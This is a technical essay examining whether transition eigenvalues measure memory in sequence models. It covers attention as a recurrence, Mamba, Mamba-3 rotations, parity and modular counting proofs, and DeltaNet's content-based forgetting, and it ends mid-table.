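The experiments on long texts changed the spectrum within one family of models. In *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models* (2025, revised 2026), Rickenbach and colleagues compared spectra across six architectures and five tasks. They hypothesized that eigenvalues gather near 1 when a task needs long memory and near 0 when it rewards selective forgetting.

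S4 and the LRU are fixed recurrences, and Mamba-2 is a gated one. The other three architectures are forms of attention, which normally has no transition matrix, so the comparison requires finding one.

### Writing attention as a recurrence

At token $i$, attention compares a query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to $i$ and mixes their values $v_j$ accordingly:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\eta_i}\sum_{j\le i}\phi(q_i)^\top\psi(k_j)\,v_j.$$

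The normaliser $\eta_i$ keeps the weights in range. In standard softmax attention, the product $\phi(q_i)^\top\psi(k_j)$ equals $\exp(q_i^\top k_j)$, and $\eta_i$ is the sum of these exponentials. Linear attention and norm attention use simpler functions $\phi$ and $\psi$, and norm attention computes $\eta_i$ from the current token alone.

Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, showed that a recurrence can compute the same sum. Let the state hold the normalised sum of all $\psi(k_j)v_j^\top$ so far. Each new token then replaces the old normaliser with the new one and adds a term:

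$$h_i = \frac{\eta_{i-1}}{\eta_i}\,h_{i-1} + \frac{1}{\eta_i}\,\psi(k_i)v_i^\top, \qquad y_i = h_i^\top\phi(q_i).$$

The transition matrix is the identity times $\eta_{i-1}/\eta_i$, so an attention head has a single eigenvalue per token. Softmax attention needs an infinitely large state, because the exponential expands into infinitely many polynomial terms, but all of them share this eigenvalue. (Both papers print $1/\eta_{i-1}$ in the write term. The derivation in Sieber and colleagues' appendix gives $1/\eta_i$, which is correct.)

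For any layer of the form $h_i = \lambda_ih_{i-1} + B_iu_i$ and $y_i = C_ih_i$, with one number $\lambda_i$ scaling the whole state, the weight of the input $u_j$ in a later output $y_t$ is

$$g_{t,j}\,C_tB_j, \qquad g_{t,j} = \prod_{i=j+1}^{t}\lambda_i.$$

The revised study uses this identity to read eigenvalues as memory. The identity holds mode by mode for diagonal matrices, but it fails if the eigenvectors change from token to token. It also takes $\lambda_i$, $B_j$ and $C_t$ as given, although they depend on the inputs, so it describes an input's weight but not the input's influence on the gates. $g_{t,j}$ can stand in for the whole weight only if $C_tB_j$ doesn't change in a way that offsets it.

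Attention violates the last condition. Suppose all the scores are equal, so that the layer averages everything it has read. At token $n$, the eigenvalue is $(n-1)/n$ and the write weight is $1/n$. After 1,000 tokens, the product of eigenvalues is 0.001 for the first token and 1 for the newest. But the first token entered with weight 1 and the newest with weight 0.001, so both contribute equally to the output. Judging by the eigenvalues alone, we would wrongly conclude that the first token had faded a thousandfold relative to the newest.

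### Spectra and scores

Rickenbach and colleagues trained small models, most with fewer than 7 million parameters. For associative recall (MQAR), they used sequences of 512 tokens with 64 key-value pairs. The other four tasks used ListOps, IMDb film reviews (the Text task), CIFAR-10 images, and, for text prediction, Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103.

| Task | S4 | LRU | Mamba-2 | Linear attention | Softmax attention | Norm attention |
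|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 55.5% | 40.1% | 53.9% | 40.9% | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| IMDb | 81.5% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 68.9% | 66.6% | 44.7% | 32.8% | 48.7% |
| MQAR | below 1.5% | below 1.5% | above 99% | below 1.5% | above 99% | below 1.5% |
| WikiText (perplexity, lower is better) | 74.3 | 60.9 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 43.0 |

On the first three tasks, which come from Long Range Arena, the models that did well had few eigenvalues near 0 and a clear peak around 1, at least in the first layer. Attention had values both near 0 and well above 1, except on ListOps, where it too had few values near 0. Rickenbach and colleagues attribute this exception to the task, because every symbol in a nested calculation matters and forgetting any of them is harmful. On MQAR and WikiText, the fixed recurrences rarely had eigenvalues near 0 and did worst or nearly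 worst. Mamba-2 had some near 0 and some near 1, and did well on both tasks.

The ListOps scores give little support to that explanation, because a spectrum from a model that hasn't learned a task well is weak evidence of what the task demands. Four of the six models score about 40%, within two points of each other, and the LRU is 20 points below its published results on both ListOps and CIFAR-10. Rickenbach and colleagues didn't optimise the hyperparameters, because they wanted models of comparable size.

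The architectures also differ in ways other than their spectra. Mamba-2 had a short convolution in front of each layer, which the attention models lacked, and only softmax and linear attention had positional embeddings. Linear attention may have failed on MQAR because the model was too small. Sieber and colleagues found that with a model width of 512 instead of 128, its accuracy on the same task approached that of softmax attention as the state grew.

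The main figures show one head per model, but the appendix adds the other heads and three more random seeds, so selective presentation is not a serious concern for the main comparison. It is more of a concern for the spectra of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a pretrained language model. The model's early layers appear to retain information and its later layers to forget it, but Rickenbach and colleagues show only seven layers, which they chose to illustrate those two patterns.

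The histograms are also hard to compare because they count different things, so nearly identical ones can describe very different memory timescales. A bar gives the share of modes for S4, where every mode operates at every step, but the share of tokens for a Mamba-2 head, which has one eigenvalue per token. Suppose that 95% of the values are 0.999 and 5% are 0.01. In S4, 95% of the modes still have 90% of their amplitude after 100 steps. In a Mamba-2 head, about five of those 100 tokens each cut the entire state to a hundredth of its size, which leaves about a ten-billionth of it and gives a time constant of 4.3 tokens.

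In the revised version, Rickenbach and colleagues correlate accuracy with the share of eigenvalues between 0.7 and 1, which they associate with retention, and the share below 0.5, which they associate with forgetting. On CIFAR-10, the weakest models have the largest share below 0.5. But an eigenvalue of 0.7 has a time constant of 2.8 steps, so the retention range includes modes that lose an input within one row of the image.

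The strongest counterexample is in the appendix by Rickenbach and colleagues. Pretraining transformers to reconstruct corrupted task data makes them perform much better on Long Range Arena. Rickenbach and colleagues examined softmax models pretrained this way on CIFAR-10 and IMDb, and found nearly the same spectra as in their own, much weaker models. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model to forget at the right places. That is possible, but a histogram of eigenvalues doesn't record where the model forgets, so it can't show whether those places are the right ones.

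### How the spectra moved in training

Training often moved the spectra far from their initial distributions. S4's eigenvalue magnitudes began mainly between 0.5 and 1 and moved to a sharp peak around 1 in every task and layer. The LRU's magnitudes started close to 1 and often drifted away, most clearly on ListOps and CIFAR-10. The spectra of Mamba-2 and softmax attention also changed substantially, while linear attention largely kept its initial distribution.

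These movements seem to conflict with the small changes that Guan and colleagues saw in S4D, which also performed well with frozen eigenvalues. The two studies used different models and starting spectra, and neither result shows that the eigenvalues needed to move. The LRU's eigenvalues moved most on the two tasks where its accuracy was 20 points below the published figure, so the movement could as easily result from poor training as from adaptation to the task.

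*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison on simulating a dynamical system. A single linear recurrent layer did much better with trainable eigenvalues than with fixed ones. Starting close to the unit circle helped, but successful training pushed the eigenvalues slightly inside it. S4's eigenvalues approached that region from below, while this layer's approached it from above. Similar end points from different starts would be good evidence of what a task demands, but here the models and tasks also differ.

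### Changing parts of the architecture

Rickenbach and colleagues next modified the models to check whether the spectra changed as their hypothesis predicts. They first gave the attention models a gate that multiplies each layer's output by a function of its input. On IMDb, the eigenvalues moved away from 0, perhaps because the gate now handled the forgetting.

On ListOps, eigenvalues near 0 appeared only after Rickenbach and colleagues added the gate, and all the attention models became more accurate. If such eigenvalues mean forgetting, this contradicts the claim that forgetting harms performance on ListOps. They acknowledge that the gated model's eigenvalues may have little influence on performance and so drift freely.

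Adding a short convolution moved the eigenvalues towards 0. It also let a single layer of softmax attention or Mamba-2 solve MQAR, which neither could do without it. Rickenbach and colleagues conclude that the recurrence then no longer has to provide long-term memory and can handle selection instead. But the convolution in Mamba-2 spans only four tokens, while a query can come hundreds of tokens after its pair, so the layer still has to keep the pairs over that distance. The convolution can link a key to the value next to it, which is probably what the one-layer models could not do.

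They also gave Mamba-2 a fixed step size, which makes its decay the same for every token, while its write weights still depend on the input. On ListOps, all its eigenvalues then stayed close to 1 and its accuracy resembled S4's. The ordinary Mamba-2 was already within two points of S4, so this mainly shows that the model didn't need input-dependent decay on this task. It doesn't show that the change in the spectrum improved anything.

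In norm attention, the eigenvalue is $\eta(u_{i-1})/\eta(u_i)$, so the choice of normaliser $\eta$ largely determines the spectrum. An exponential normaliser makes this ratio vary widely between neighbouring tokens, while a sigmoid, which levels off at 1, keeps it closer to 1. Rickenbach and colleagues found both patterns, and the exponential version did substantially worse on CIFAR-10. Sieber and colleagues had compared exponential, sigmoid and softplus normalisers on CIFAR-10 and MQAR, and found that all three performed similarly, with the exponential slightly ahead. The two studies' models differed in other respects, so the spectrum may matter in some set-ups, but it didn't reliably predict which normaliser would work best.

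### Hiding pixels with high or low eigenvalues

Rickenbach and colleagues tested more directly whether the eigenvalues identify the pixels that a classifier uses. Their norm-attention model with a convolution classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and they selected 890 of these images (the appendix gives 790). In each image they hid either pixels with low eigenvalues in the first layer, pixels with eigenvalues near 1, or random pixels, always in equal numbers.

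Hiding pixels with eigenvalues near 1 caused about five times as many errors as hiding pixels with low eigenvalues. The pattern was the same whether the replacement was grey, white, black or the pixels' inverted values. This test is better evidence than the histograms because it changes the input and compares pixels within one model.

The eigenvalues clearly carry information about which pixels matter to this model. It is less clear whether that information is about memory, because $\lambda_i$ scales what the state held before pixel $i$, while how long pixel $i$ stays in the state depends on later eigenvalues. In norm attention, the formula for $y_i$ also shows that the weight of pixel $i$ in every later output does not depend on that pixel's normaliser.

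A low eigenvalue means that the normaliser $\eta_i$ is much larger than $\eta_{i-1}$, so the layer divides its output at pixel $i$ by a larger number. Later layers then receive a weaker signal from that pixel, which could make it less important without any forgetting. The image itself may also matter, because neighbouring pixels with similar normalisers probably look alike, and a replaced pixel stands out more in a uniform area than in a busy one.

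### The same layer with different eigenvalues

The difficulty with attention is an instance of a general one. In a fixed recurrence, a change of coordinates $z = Th$ turns the transition matrix $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. In a recurrence that changes from token to token, the coordinates can change too. With $z_t = T_th_t$, the layer becomes

$$z_t = T_t\Lambda_tT_{t-1}^{-1}\,z_{t-1} + T_tB_tu_t, \qquad y_t = C_tT_t^{-1}z_t.$$

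The output is identical for every input, but $T_t$ and $T_{t-1}$ differ, so the eigenvalues generally change.

For a single decay factor $\lambda_t$ that is never zero, choose

$$T_t = \frac{1}{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_t}.$$

Then $T_t\lambda_tT_{t-1}^{-1} = 1$ at every step, and the decay has moved into the write and readout weights. With $\lambda = 0.9$ throughout, the new layer never shrinks its state. It multiplies each input by a growing factor when it writes, about 38,000 by step 100, and divides by the current factor when it reads, so older inputs fade from the output exactly as before. Someone who looked only at the new transition factors would wrongly conclude that the layer remembers everything.

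Attention can be written with its normaliser inside or outside the recurrence. *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2025) leaves it outside and applies it only when forming the output. The transition matrix of softmax, linear and norm attention is then the identity, so every eigenvalue is 1. For linear and norm attention, multiplying the earlier state by $\eta_i$ converts one form into the other.

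Sieber and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that the normaliser cancels between the transition and write terms when one computes the output. If a norm-attention layer has normalisers 1, 100 and 1 at three successive tokens, the eigenvalues at the second and third are 0.01 and 100. The state returns to its earlier scale and nothing is lost, even though these eigenvalues, read as memory, suggest near-complete forgetting followed by an explosion. The calculation therefore does not support Rickenbach and colleagues' interpretation of low values in attention as selective forgetting, or of values above 1 as possible instability.

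One could fix the coordinates by convention, for instance by requiring each transition factor to depend only on the current token, as in Mamba. This would rule out the transformation with accumulated decay, which depends on the whole history. It would also rule out the form of attention that Rickenbach and colleagues analyse, because its eigenvalue also depends on the previous token. For norm attention, it would leave the form whose eigenvalues are all 1.

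### What survives a change of coordinates

There is a better defence of decay rates. Suppose that the coordinate changes stay within bounds, so that neither $T_t$ nor its inverse ever stretches a vector by more than a factor $M$. Between steps $s$ and $t$, the product of transition matrices becomes

$$T_t\,(\Lambda_t\cdots\Lambda_{s+1})\,T_s^{-1}.$$

Its size can change by at most a factor of $M^2$, regardless of the number of steps, so the average decay rate per step changes by at most $2\ln M/(t-s)$, which goes to zero as $t-s$ grows. The transformation that removed all the decay at $\lambda = 0.9$ isn't bounded, because its scale grew without limit.

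Individual eigenvalues can still change a lot. If $T_t$ alternates between 1 and 10, a constant decay of 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.09 on alternate steps. A histogram would show half the values far above 1 and half near 0, but the product over two steps is still 0.81. For a gated recurrence with one factor per token, the meaningful quantity is the average of $-\ln\lambda_t$ along the sequence, whose reciprocal is the long-run time constant.

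For both norm attention and softmax attention with bounded scores, this average gives a long-run exponential decay rate of zero. In norm attention, the product from token $j$ to token $t$ is $\eta_j/\eta_t$, which stays bounded as long as the normaliser does. In softmax attention, $\eta_t$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the product falls only as $1/t$. Any eigenvalues near 0 must therefore be largely offset by others above 1, and the spectra Rickenbach and colleagues measured contain both.

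For Mamba-2, the same average can show real exponential forgetting, but its precision depends on sequence length. With $M = 10$, a coordinate change can make a layer that retains everything appear to decay by a factor of 0.955 per step over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the apparent factor can't fall below 0.9995. Long-run rates are therefore well defined for long texts but can be quite ambiguous for the short sequences in many synthetic tasks. The full weight $C_tB_jg_{t,j}$ avoids this ambiguity at any length because the coordinate changes cancel.

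### Slow decay in fixed and gated recurrences

Researchers often repeat the claim that moving eigenvalues toward 1 hurts gated models on tasks with long sequences. This would suggest that eigenvalues near 1 don't serve the same purpose in every architecture. The claim goes back to a short passage in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, published in March 2024.

Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger compared published results for four fixed recurrences on Long Range Arena with their own runs of two gated layers, Mamba's S6 and the one from Griffin. The fixed models averaged 86% to 87%, and the gated ones averaged 67% and 62%. They found this surprising because time-varying systems, such as the gated models, include fixed ones as a special case. So they changed the initialisation of both gated models to force the eigenvalues closer to the unit circle. Both models then did considerably worse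 or failed to learn anything useful. They wrote that the behaviour was "not well understood".

They gave no scores for this experiment and didn't describe how they moved the eigenvalues. The method matters because lowering $\Delta$ in Mamba also weakens every write, and in Griffin's layer a decay factor of 0.999 reduces the write weight to 0.045. Either model may have failed because too little entered its state, rather than because too much stayed there.

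*Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) offers another possible explanation for why slow decay is harder to use in a gated model, even when the task calls for it. It proves that training S6 becomes less stable relative to S4D as sequences get longer, assuming $\Delta$ shrinks so that the memory spans the whole sequence. For Path-X, it calls the difference in stability dramatic. The supporting experiment used random inputs with no long-range dependency, so the instability doesn't require a difficult task.

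The benefit of slow decay is better supported for fixed recurrences, for example by the S4D gains that Liu and Li reported in *Autocorrelation Matters*. Slow decay can also help gated models. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) initialized Mamba and Mamba-2 with transition factors close to 1, so that they resembled linear attention, and both learned recall tasks better. Of the changes tested in Mamba, only this one had a substantial effect, and setting $\Delta$ close to 1 had no apparent benefit. Mamba-2 improved further, often reaching 100% accuracy, when its read and write directions also started out aligned and its convolution initially passed tokens through unchanged. The failure on Long Range Arena therefore does not extend to all gated recurrences with eigenvalues near 1.

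## Parity and the delta rule: when decay rates are the wrong thing to read

Eigenvalues of 1 and −1 have the same magnitude, so the formula gives both an infinite time constant. A layer can nevertheless do things with one that it can't do with the other. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a bit string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. It is the simplest state-tracking task, in which a model has to keep the current state of a process that each input changes. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a solution that needs only one number:

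$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0, \quad a(0) = 1, \quad a(1) = -1.$$

A zero leaves $h$ unchanged, and a one replaces it with $1-h$. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the state runs through 1, 1, 0, 1, which is correct because the string has three ones, an odd number.

With $a(1) = 1$ the state counts the ones instead. The count doesn't decay, but the rest of the layer has to compute whether it is odd, which changes with every increment. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the count also stops increasing at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back down. In 32-bit floating point it stops at about 16.8 million.

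The magnitude of $a(1)$ still determines how quickly the parity bit fades. If $a(1)$ is −0.99, each 1 in the input shrinks the gap between the odd and even states by 1%, and only 8% of the gap is left after 256 ones. The time constant therefore measures how long the parity bit stays readable, but we can't use it to determine whether the layer has a parity bit.

### Why non-negative eigenvalues fail

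Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finitely many layers and finite precision can't compute parity for inputs of every length if all the eigenvalues of its transition matrices are non-negative real numbers. Sarrof and colleagues had already shown this for diagonal matrices. The new proof also covers non-diagonal matrices, including those of DeltaNet.

It uses a string that consists only of ones. The transition matrix $A$ and the write term $B$ are then the same at every step, and after $k$ ones the state is

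$$H_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^iB + A^kH_0.$$

Each entry of $A^k$ is a sum of terms of the form $c\binom{k}{m}\lambda^{k-m}$. If every $\lambda$ is non-negative, no term changes sign as $k$ grows, and eventually one of them dominates. The entry then either runs off to infinity or settles towards a limit from one side. Since a computer has only finitely many numbers, rounding gives the same value from some $k$ onwards. With $\lambda = 0.9$, for example, the state approaches 10, and in 32-bit arithmetic it stops changing after roughly 140 ones. The next layer then receives a constant input, so the same argument applies to it, while the correct answer keeps alternating. (The proof simplifies the rounding: it computes the matrix products exactly and rounds afterwards.)

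The powers of a negative eigenvalue alternate in sign, so the states after even and odd numbers of ones can settle at two different values.

A negative eigenvalue isn't enough if the recurrence is fixed, because the state flips at every step, whether the bit is 1 or 0. S4D can have negative or complex eigenvalues and Mamba's transitions depend on the input, but stacking the two doesn't solve parity when all the layers are diagonal, as Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*. Their proof uses strings of repeated blocks, each with some zeros followed by an odd number of ones, so parity flips once per block. The product of Mamba's matrices over a block is still non-negative, and a fixed recurrence oscillates at a rate that doesn't depend on the block's length. In their experiment, a two-layer model of S4D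 and Mamba reached 100% accuracy on strings of length 8 but 50%, which is chance, on longer ones. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network reached 100% on both.

### Counting to three

Stacked layers whose eigenvalues are all real also cannot count ones modulo 3. On a string of ones, the first layer ends up alternating between at most two states. The second layer receives that alternating input and can produce a cycle of length four, and the third can produce a cycle of length eight. The cycle lengths are always powers of two, so no layer can produce the cycle of length three that the task requires.

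Grazzi and colleagues prove that to count modulo any number that isn't a power of two, the network needs some layer $i$ in which a product of $2^{i-1}$ transition matrices has a non-real eigenvalue. Real diagonal and triangular matrices never meet this condition, because their products are also triangular, with real eigenvalues on the diagonal. A rotation by 120 degrees meets it with eigenvalues $e^{\pm 2\pi i/3}$, which again have magnitude 1 and an infinite time constant.

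Khavari and colleagues summarise a separate limit that Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024. With a fixed number of layers, linear recurrences like those in S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Complexity theorists widely believe that this class excludes tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that a recurrence whose transition matrix is neither diagonal nor fixed can exceed this limit.

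The two limits rest on different assumptions about precision. Merrill and colleagues' result for diagonal models holds even if precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. A counter needs $\log_2(t+1)$ bits for $t$ steps, so under that assumption a model can count and solve parity. Mamba has trouble with parity because of the signs of its eigenvalues together with fixed precision, but it would have trouble tracking permutations of five objects whatever its diagonal eigenvalues were.

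### Training with negative eigenvalues

To allow negative eigenvalues, Grazzi and colleagues replaced Mamba's decay factor $s$ with $2s - 1$ and doubled the coefficient $\beta$ in DeltaNet, which widened the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. A very large step size $\Delta$, which clears the state in the original Mamba, now gives a factor near −1 and preserves the state with its sign reversed. Setting $s = 0.5$ now clears the state, whereas in the original it gives a half-life of one token.

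They trained each model on strings of 3 to 40 items and tested it on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Model and eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, [0, 1] | 0% | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| Mamba, [−1, 1] | 100% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| DeltaNet, [0, 1] | 1.7% | 31.4% | 19.4% |
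| DeltaNet, [−1, 1] | 100% | 97.1% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 2.2% | 3.1% | 6.7% |

The parity results agree with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't imply them, because it concerns strings of unlimited length. At 256 bits, a model with non-negative eigenvalues could still count the ones if its state had enough precision. Mamba evidently didn't learn to count them, or didn't learn to tell odd counts from even ones. On modular arithmetic without brackets, Mamba improved much less than DeltaNet, as expected of a diagonal model with only real eigenvalues.

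Grazzi and colleagues also trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models on 100 billion tokens. DeltaNet with the wider range had lower perplexity on code and mathematics, where tracking a state should help, and slightly higher perplexity on trivia questions. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 52.4%, compared with 53.1% with the original range. The same change made a 370-million-parameter Mamba worse on all four kinds of text. Grazzi and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more training before they benefit from the extra ability.

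Allowing negative eigenvalues may help language models for reasons other than state tracking. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) trained 340-million-parameter versions of DeltaNet and two of its successors with negative eigenvalues allowed, and they became better at retrieving information from their context. But the paper's own model, which rescales the updates in another way, did better still without using negative eigenvalues, even though it could have learned them.

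### Rotations in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 obtains complex eigenvalues directly. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, group the numbers in the state into pairs, and each token both shrinks a pair and rotates it:

$$\rho_t\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_t & -\sin\theta_t\\ \sin\theta_t & \cos\theta_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mamba-3's transition eigenvalues are $\rho_te^{\pm i\theta_t}$. Parity needs a half turn for each 1 and no turn for each 0. In the reported tests, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets. With rotation angles that didn't depend on the token, it scored 1.6% and 20.7%.

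For speed, Lahoti and colleagues apply the accumulated rotation to the write and read weights instead of to the state, which leaves only the positive number $\rho_t$ in the transition. This is a change of coordinates, like the one that moved all the decay out of a gated layer in the comparison of six architectures, and it leaves the outputs identical. So a layer can solve parity while every eigenvalue of the transition matrix in its code is positive. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the write weights depend only on the current input. Here they depend on the running total of all the angles so far, which tracks the state.

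Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, tested whether the rotation matters or only the coupling between the two numbers in a pair. They built variants with the same coupled pairs but real eigenvalues. These variants scored about 3% on parity, where Mamba-3 scored 100%, and below 1% on counting modulo 3, where Mamba-3 scored 95.3%.

They also changed the angles in trained models of 1.5 billion parameters but left every decay factor unchanged. The table gives perplexity on books at 64,000 tokens. The MIMO version of Mamba-3 writes several inputs to the state at once.

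| Change to the trained model | Standard version | MIMO version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Decay factors permuted | 125 | 24.9 |
| Angles permuted | 149 | 65.7 |
| Angles set to zero | 851 | 309 |
| Angles reversed | 1,527 | 73.9 |

Setting the angles to zero ruins the predictions without changing the time constants. Permuting the decay factors in the MIMO version has little effect, but this result is harder to interpret because the factors may just be similar to one another.

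Much of the damage seems to come from a mismatch between writing and reading. When Liang and Song removed the rotation for the last 100 tokens, the standard version's perplexity rose to 251 if they removed it from the read weights alone and to 43 if they removed it from both the read and write weights. Models can also learn to do without rotation, since those they trained from scratch without it still predicted stably on texts longer than those in training. On LongBench-E, rotation made little difference at 187 million parameters but raised the score from 10.6 to 13.2 at 444 million.

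### DeltaNet: forgetting by content

In all the diagonal models, forgetting is a matter of time, even if each token sets its own pace. DeltaNet forgets by content. Its state $S$ is a matrix that works as a lookup table: reading it with a key $k$ returns the value $S^\top k$. To store a new value $v$ under the key, the layer moves what it finds there a share $\beta$ of the way towards $v$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_tk_t\left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top = \left(I - \beta_tk_tk_t^\top\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_tk_tv_t^\top.$$

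With a key of length 1 and $\beta = 1$, the new value replaces the old one exactly. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) shows that the transition matrix $I - \beta kk^\top$ has one eigenvalue equal to $1-\beta$, in the direction of the key, and that all the others are 1. If the keys have 128 dimensions, 127 of the 128 eigenvalues are 1 at every token of any text, so a histogram of them would suggest that the layer forgets almost nothing.

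How much it actually forgets depends on how the keys relate to one another. Take two dimensions, $\beta = 1$, and two keys 30 degrees apart that alternate. The transition matrices are

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.433\\-0.433&0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&-0.433\\0&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $M_1$ and $M_2$ have eigenvalues 0 and 1, so applying either one repeatedly would preserve part of the state forever. Their product has eigenvalues 0 and 0.75, because each matrix projects the state onto the line perpendicular to its key, and the two lines are 30 degrees apart. Moving from one line to the other multiplies the state's length by $\cos 30° = 0.866$, so a pair of steps multiplies it by 0.75. Alternating the matrices therefore gives a time constant of 7 steps, although the largest eigenvalue of each matrix implies an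 infinite one.

With $\beta = 2$ and the same keys, each transition is a reflection with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The product of two such reflections is a rotation by twice the angle between their keys.

| Angle between the keys | β = 1: left after each pair of steps | β = 1: time constant (steps) | β = 2: rotation per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 99.2% | 262 | 10° |
| 30° | 75% | 7.0 | 60° |
| 60° | 25% | 1.4 | 120° |
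| 90° | nothing | 0 | 180° |

The individual matrices have the same eigenvalues in every row. With keys 60 degrees apart and $\beta = 2$, the layer counts pairs of tokens modulo 3, even though each transition matrix has only real eigenvalues. This is why Grazzi and colleagues state their counting theorem in terms of products of matrices for the deeper layers.

A reflection can also swap two coordinates of the state, which can represent swapping two objects that a model has to track. Grazzi and colleagues tested this with rearrangements of five objects. When each input swapped at most two objects, a single DeltaNet layer with the range [−1, 1] learned the task fully, while five layers with the range [0, 1] generalised only slightly beyond the training length. All the models did substantially worse when an input could move three objects. Using four tokens to represent each rearrangement helped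 a five-layer DeltaNet stay accurate up to a length of about 200 tokens.

In more dimensions forgetting is slower, because each key touches only one direction. Suppose the keys point in random directions in $n$ dimensions. The expected squared length of the old state then shrinks at each token by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{\beta(2-\beta)}{n}.$$

With $n = 128$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives a time constant of about 255 tokens. At $\beta = 2$ the factor is 1 and nothing fades. Real keys aren't random, though. If a text keeps returning to a few subjects, the model would quickly overwrite the entries for those subjects and could leave others intact for thousands of tokens.

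### What can replace the spectrum

Products of matrices can also behave in the opposite way. In the earlier example, two matrices have only zero eigenvalues, but alternating them can double the state at every step. If their order is random, the same matrix soon comes up twice in a row and sets the state to zero. Mathematicians have defined several growth rates for matrix products, and no single one describes this pair.

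The joint spectral radius is the fastest growth per step that any order of the matrices can produce, which is 2 for this pair. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes its main use: a system that switches between matrices is guaranteed to be stable exactly when the joint spectral radius is below 1. It is hard to compute, as *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* explains. In DeltaNet it is always 1, because repeating the same key forever preserves everything in the other directions, so it is of little use for measuring memory. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025) discusses two alternatives, the slowest possible growth and the growth rate when the matrices come in random order.

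Lyapunov exponents describe the sequence of matrices that a particular input produces. For a starting state $u$, the exponent is

$$\ell = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\ln\left\|A_t\cdots A_1u\right\|,$$

and $-1/\ell$ is the time constant in steps. Different starting directions can have different exponents. If the matrices are diagonal, each exponent is the average of $\ln|\lambda|$ for one mode, the same average that gave the long-run decay of a gated recurrence. For the two keys 30 degrees apart, the largest exponent is $\ln 0.866 = -0.144$, which gives 7 steps again.

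When keys point in random directions, the exponent differs from an average over many texts. In two dimensions with $\beta = 1$, the exponent is exactly $-\ln 2$, so a typical state loses half its length at every step. The expected squared length also halves at every step, but this corresponds to losing only 29% of the length. A few sequences in which successive keys are nearly parallel dominate that expectation.

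Computing the exponents directly from the definition rarely works. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) relates them to the singular values of the long product and calls computing them this way numerically impractical. In the example with two keys, the state shrinks by a factor of about $10^{62}$ after 1,000 steps, which is beyond the range of 32-bit numbers. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses the standard alternative, which starts with a set of perpendicular unit vectors. Each step multiplies the vectors by the matrix, makes them perpendicular again, records the logarithm of each vector's length, and rescales them to unit length. The average of each vector's logarithms over all steps is one of the exponents.

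Both papers study nonlinear recurrent networks, where the matrices only locally approximate how a small disturbance spreads. The calculation would be simpler in DeltaNet because, once the keys and $\beta$ are given, the transition matrices describe exactly how the old state carries over. As with diagonal gated layers, this calculation leaves out an input's effect on later keys and gates.

An exponent describes behavior over an infinitely long text, so for a finite stretch the singular values of the product $A_t\cdots A_{s+1}$ are more informative. Each gives the fraction of the state that survives along one direction. If the stretch contains 20 orthogonal keys with $\beta = 1$, then 20 singular values are 0 and the rest are 1. The layer has completely overwritten 20 entries and left the others unchanged, which no single time constant could express.

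To follow a particular token $s$, we can compute its full weight in the output at step $t$:

$$\beta_s\,q_t^\top A_t\cdots A_{s+1}k_s,$$

where $q_t$ is the key with which the layer reads the table. This also accounts for what the layer looks up.

### The successors of DeltaNet

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the transition matrices of several recent models. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen's language models use, adds a decay gate $\alpha$ for the whole state. Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot's Kimi Linear, has a separate gate for each channel. RWKV-7 replaces the symmetric correction $\beta kk^\top$ with a more flexible one, and DeltaProduct multiplies several DeltaNet matrices for each token.

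| Model | Transition matrix | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta kk^\top$ | $1-\beta$ once, otherwise 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha(I - \beta kk^\top)$ | $\alpha(1-\beta)$ once, otherwise $\alpha$ |
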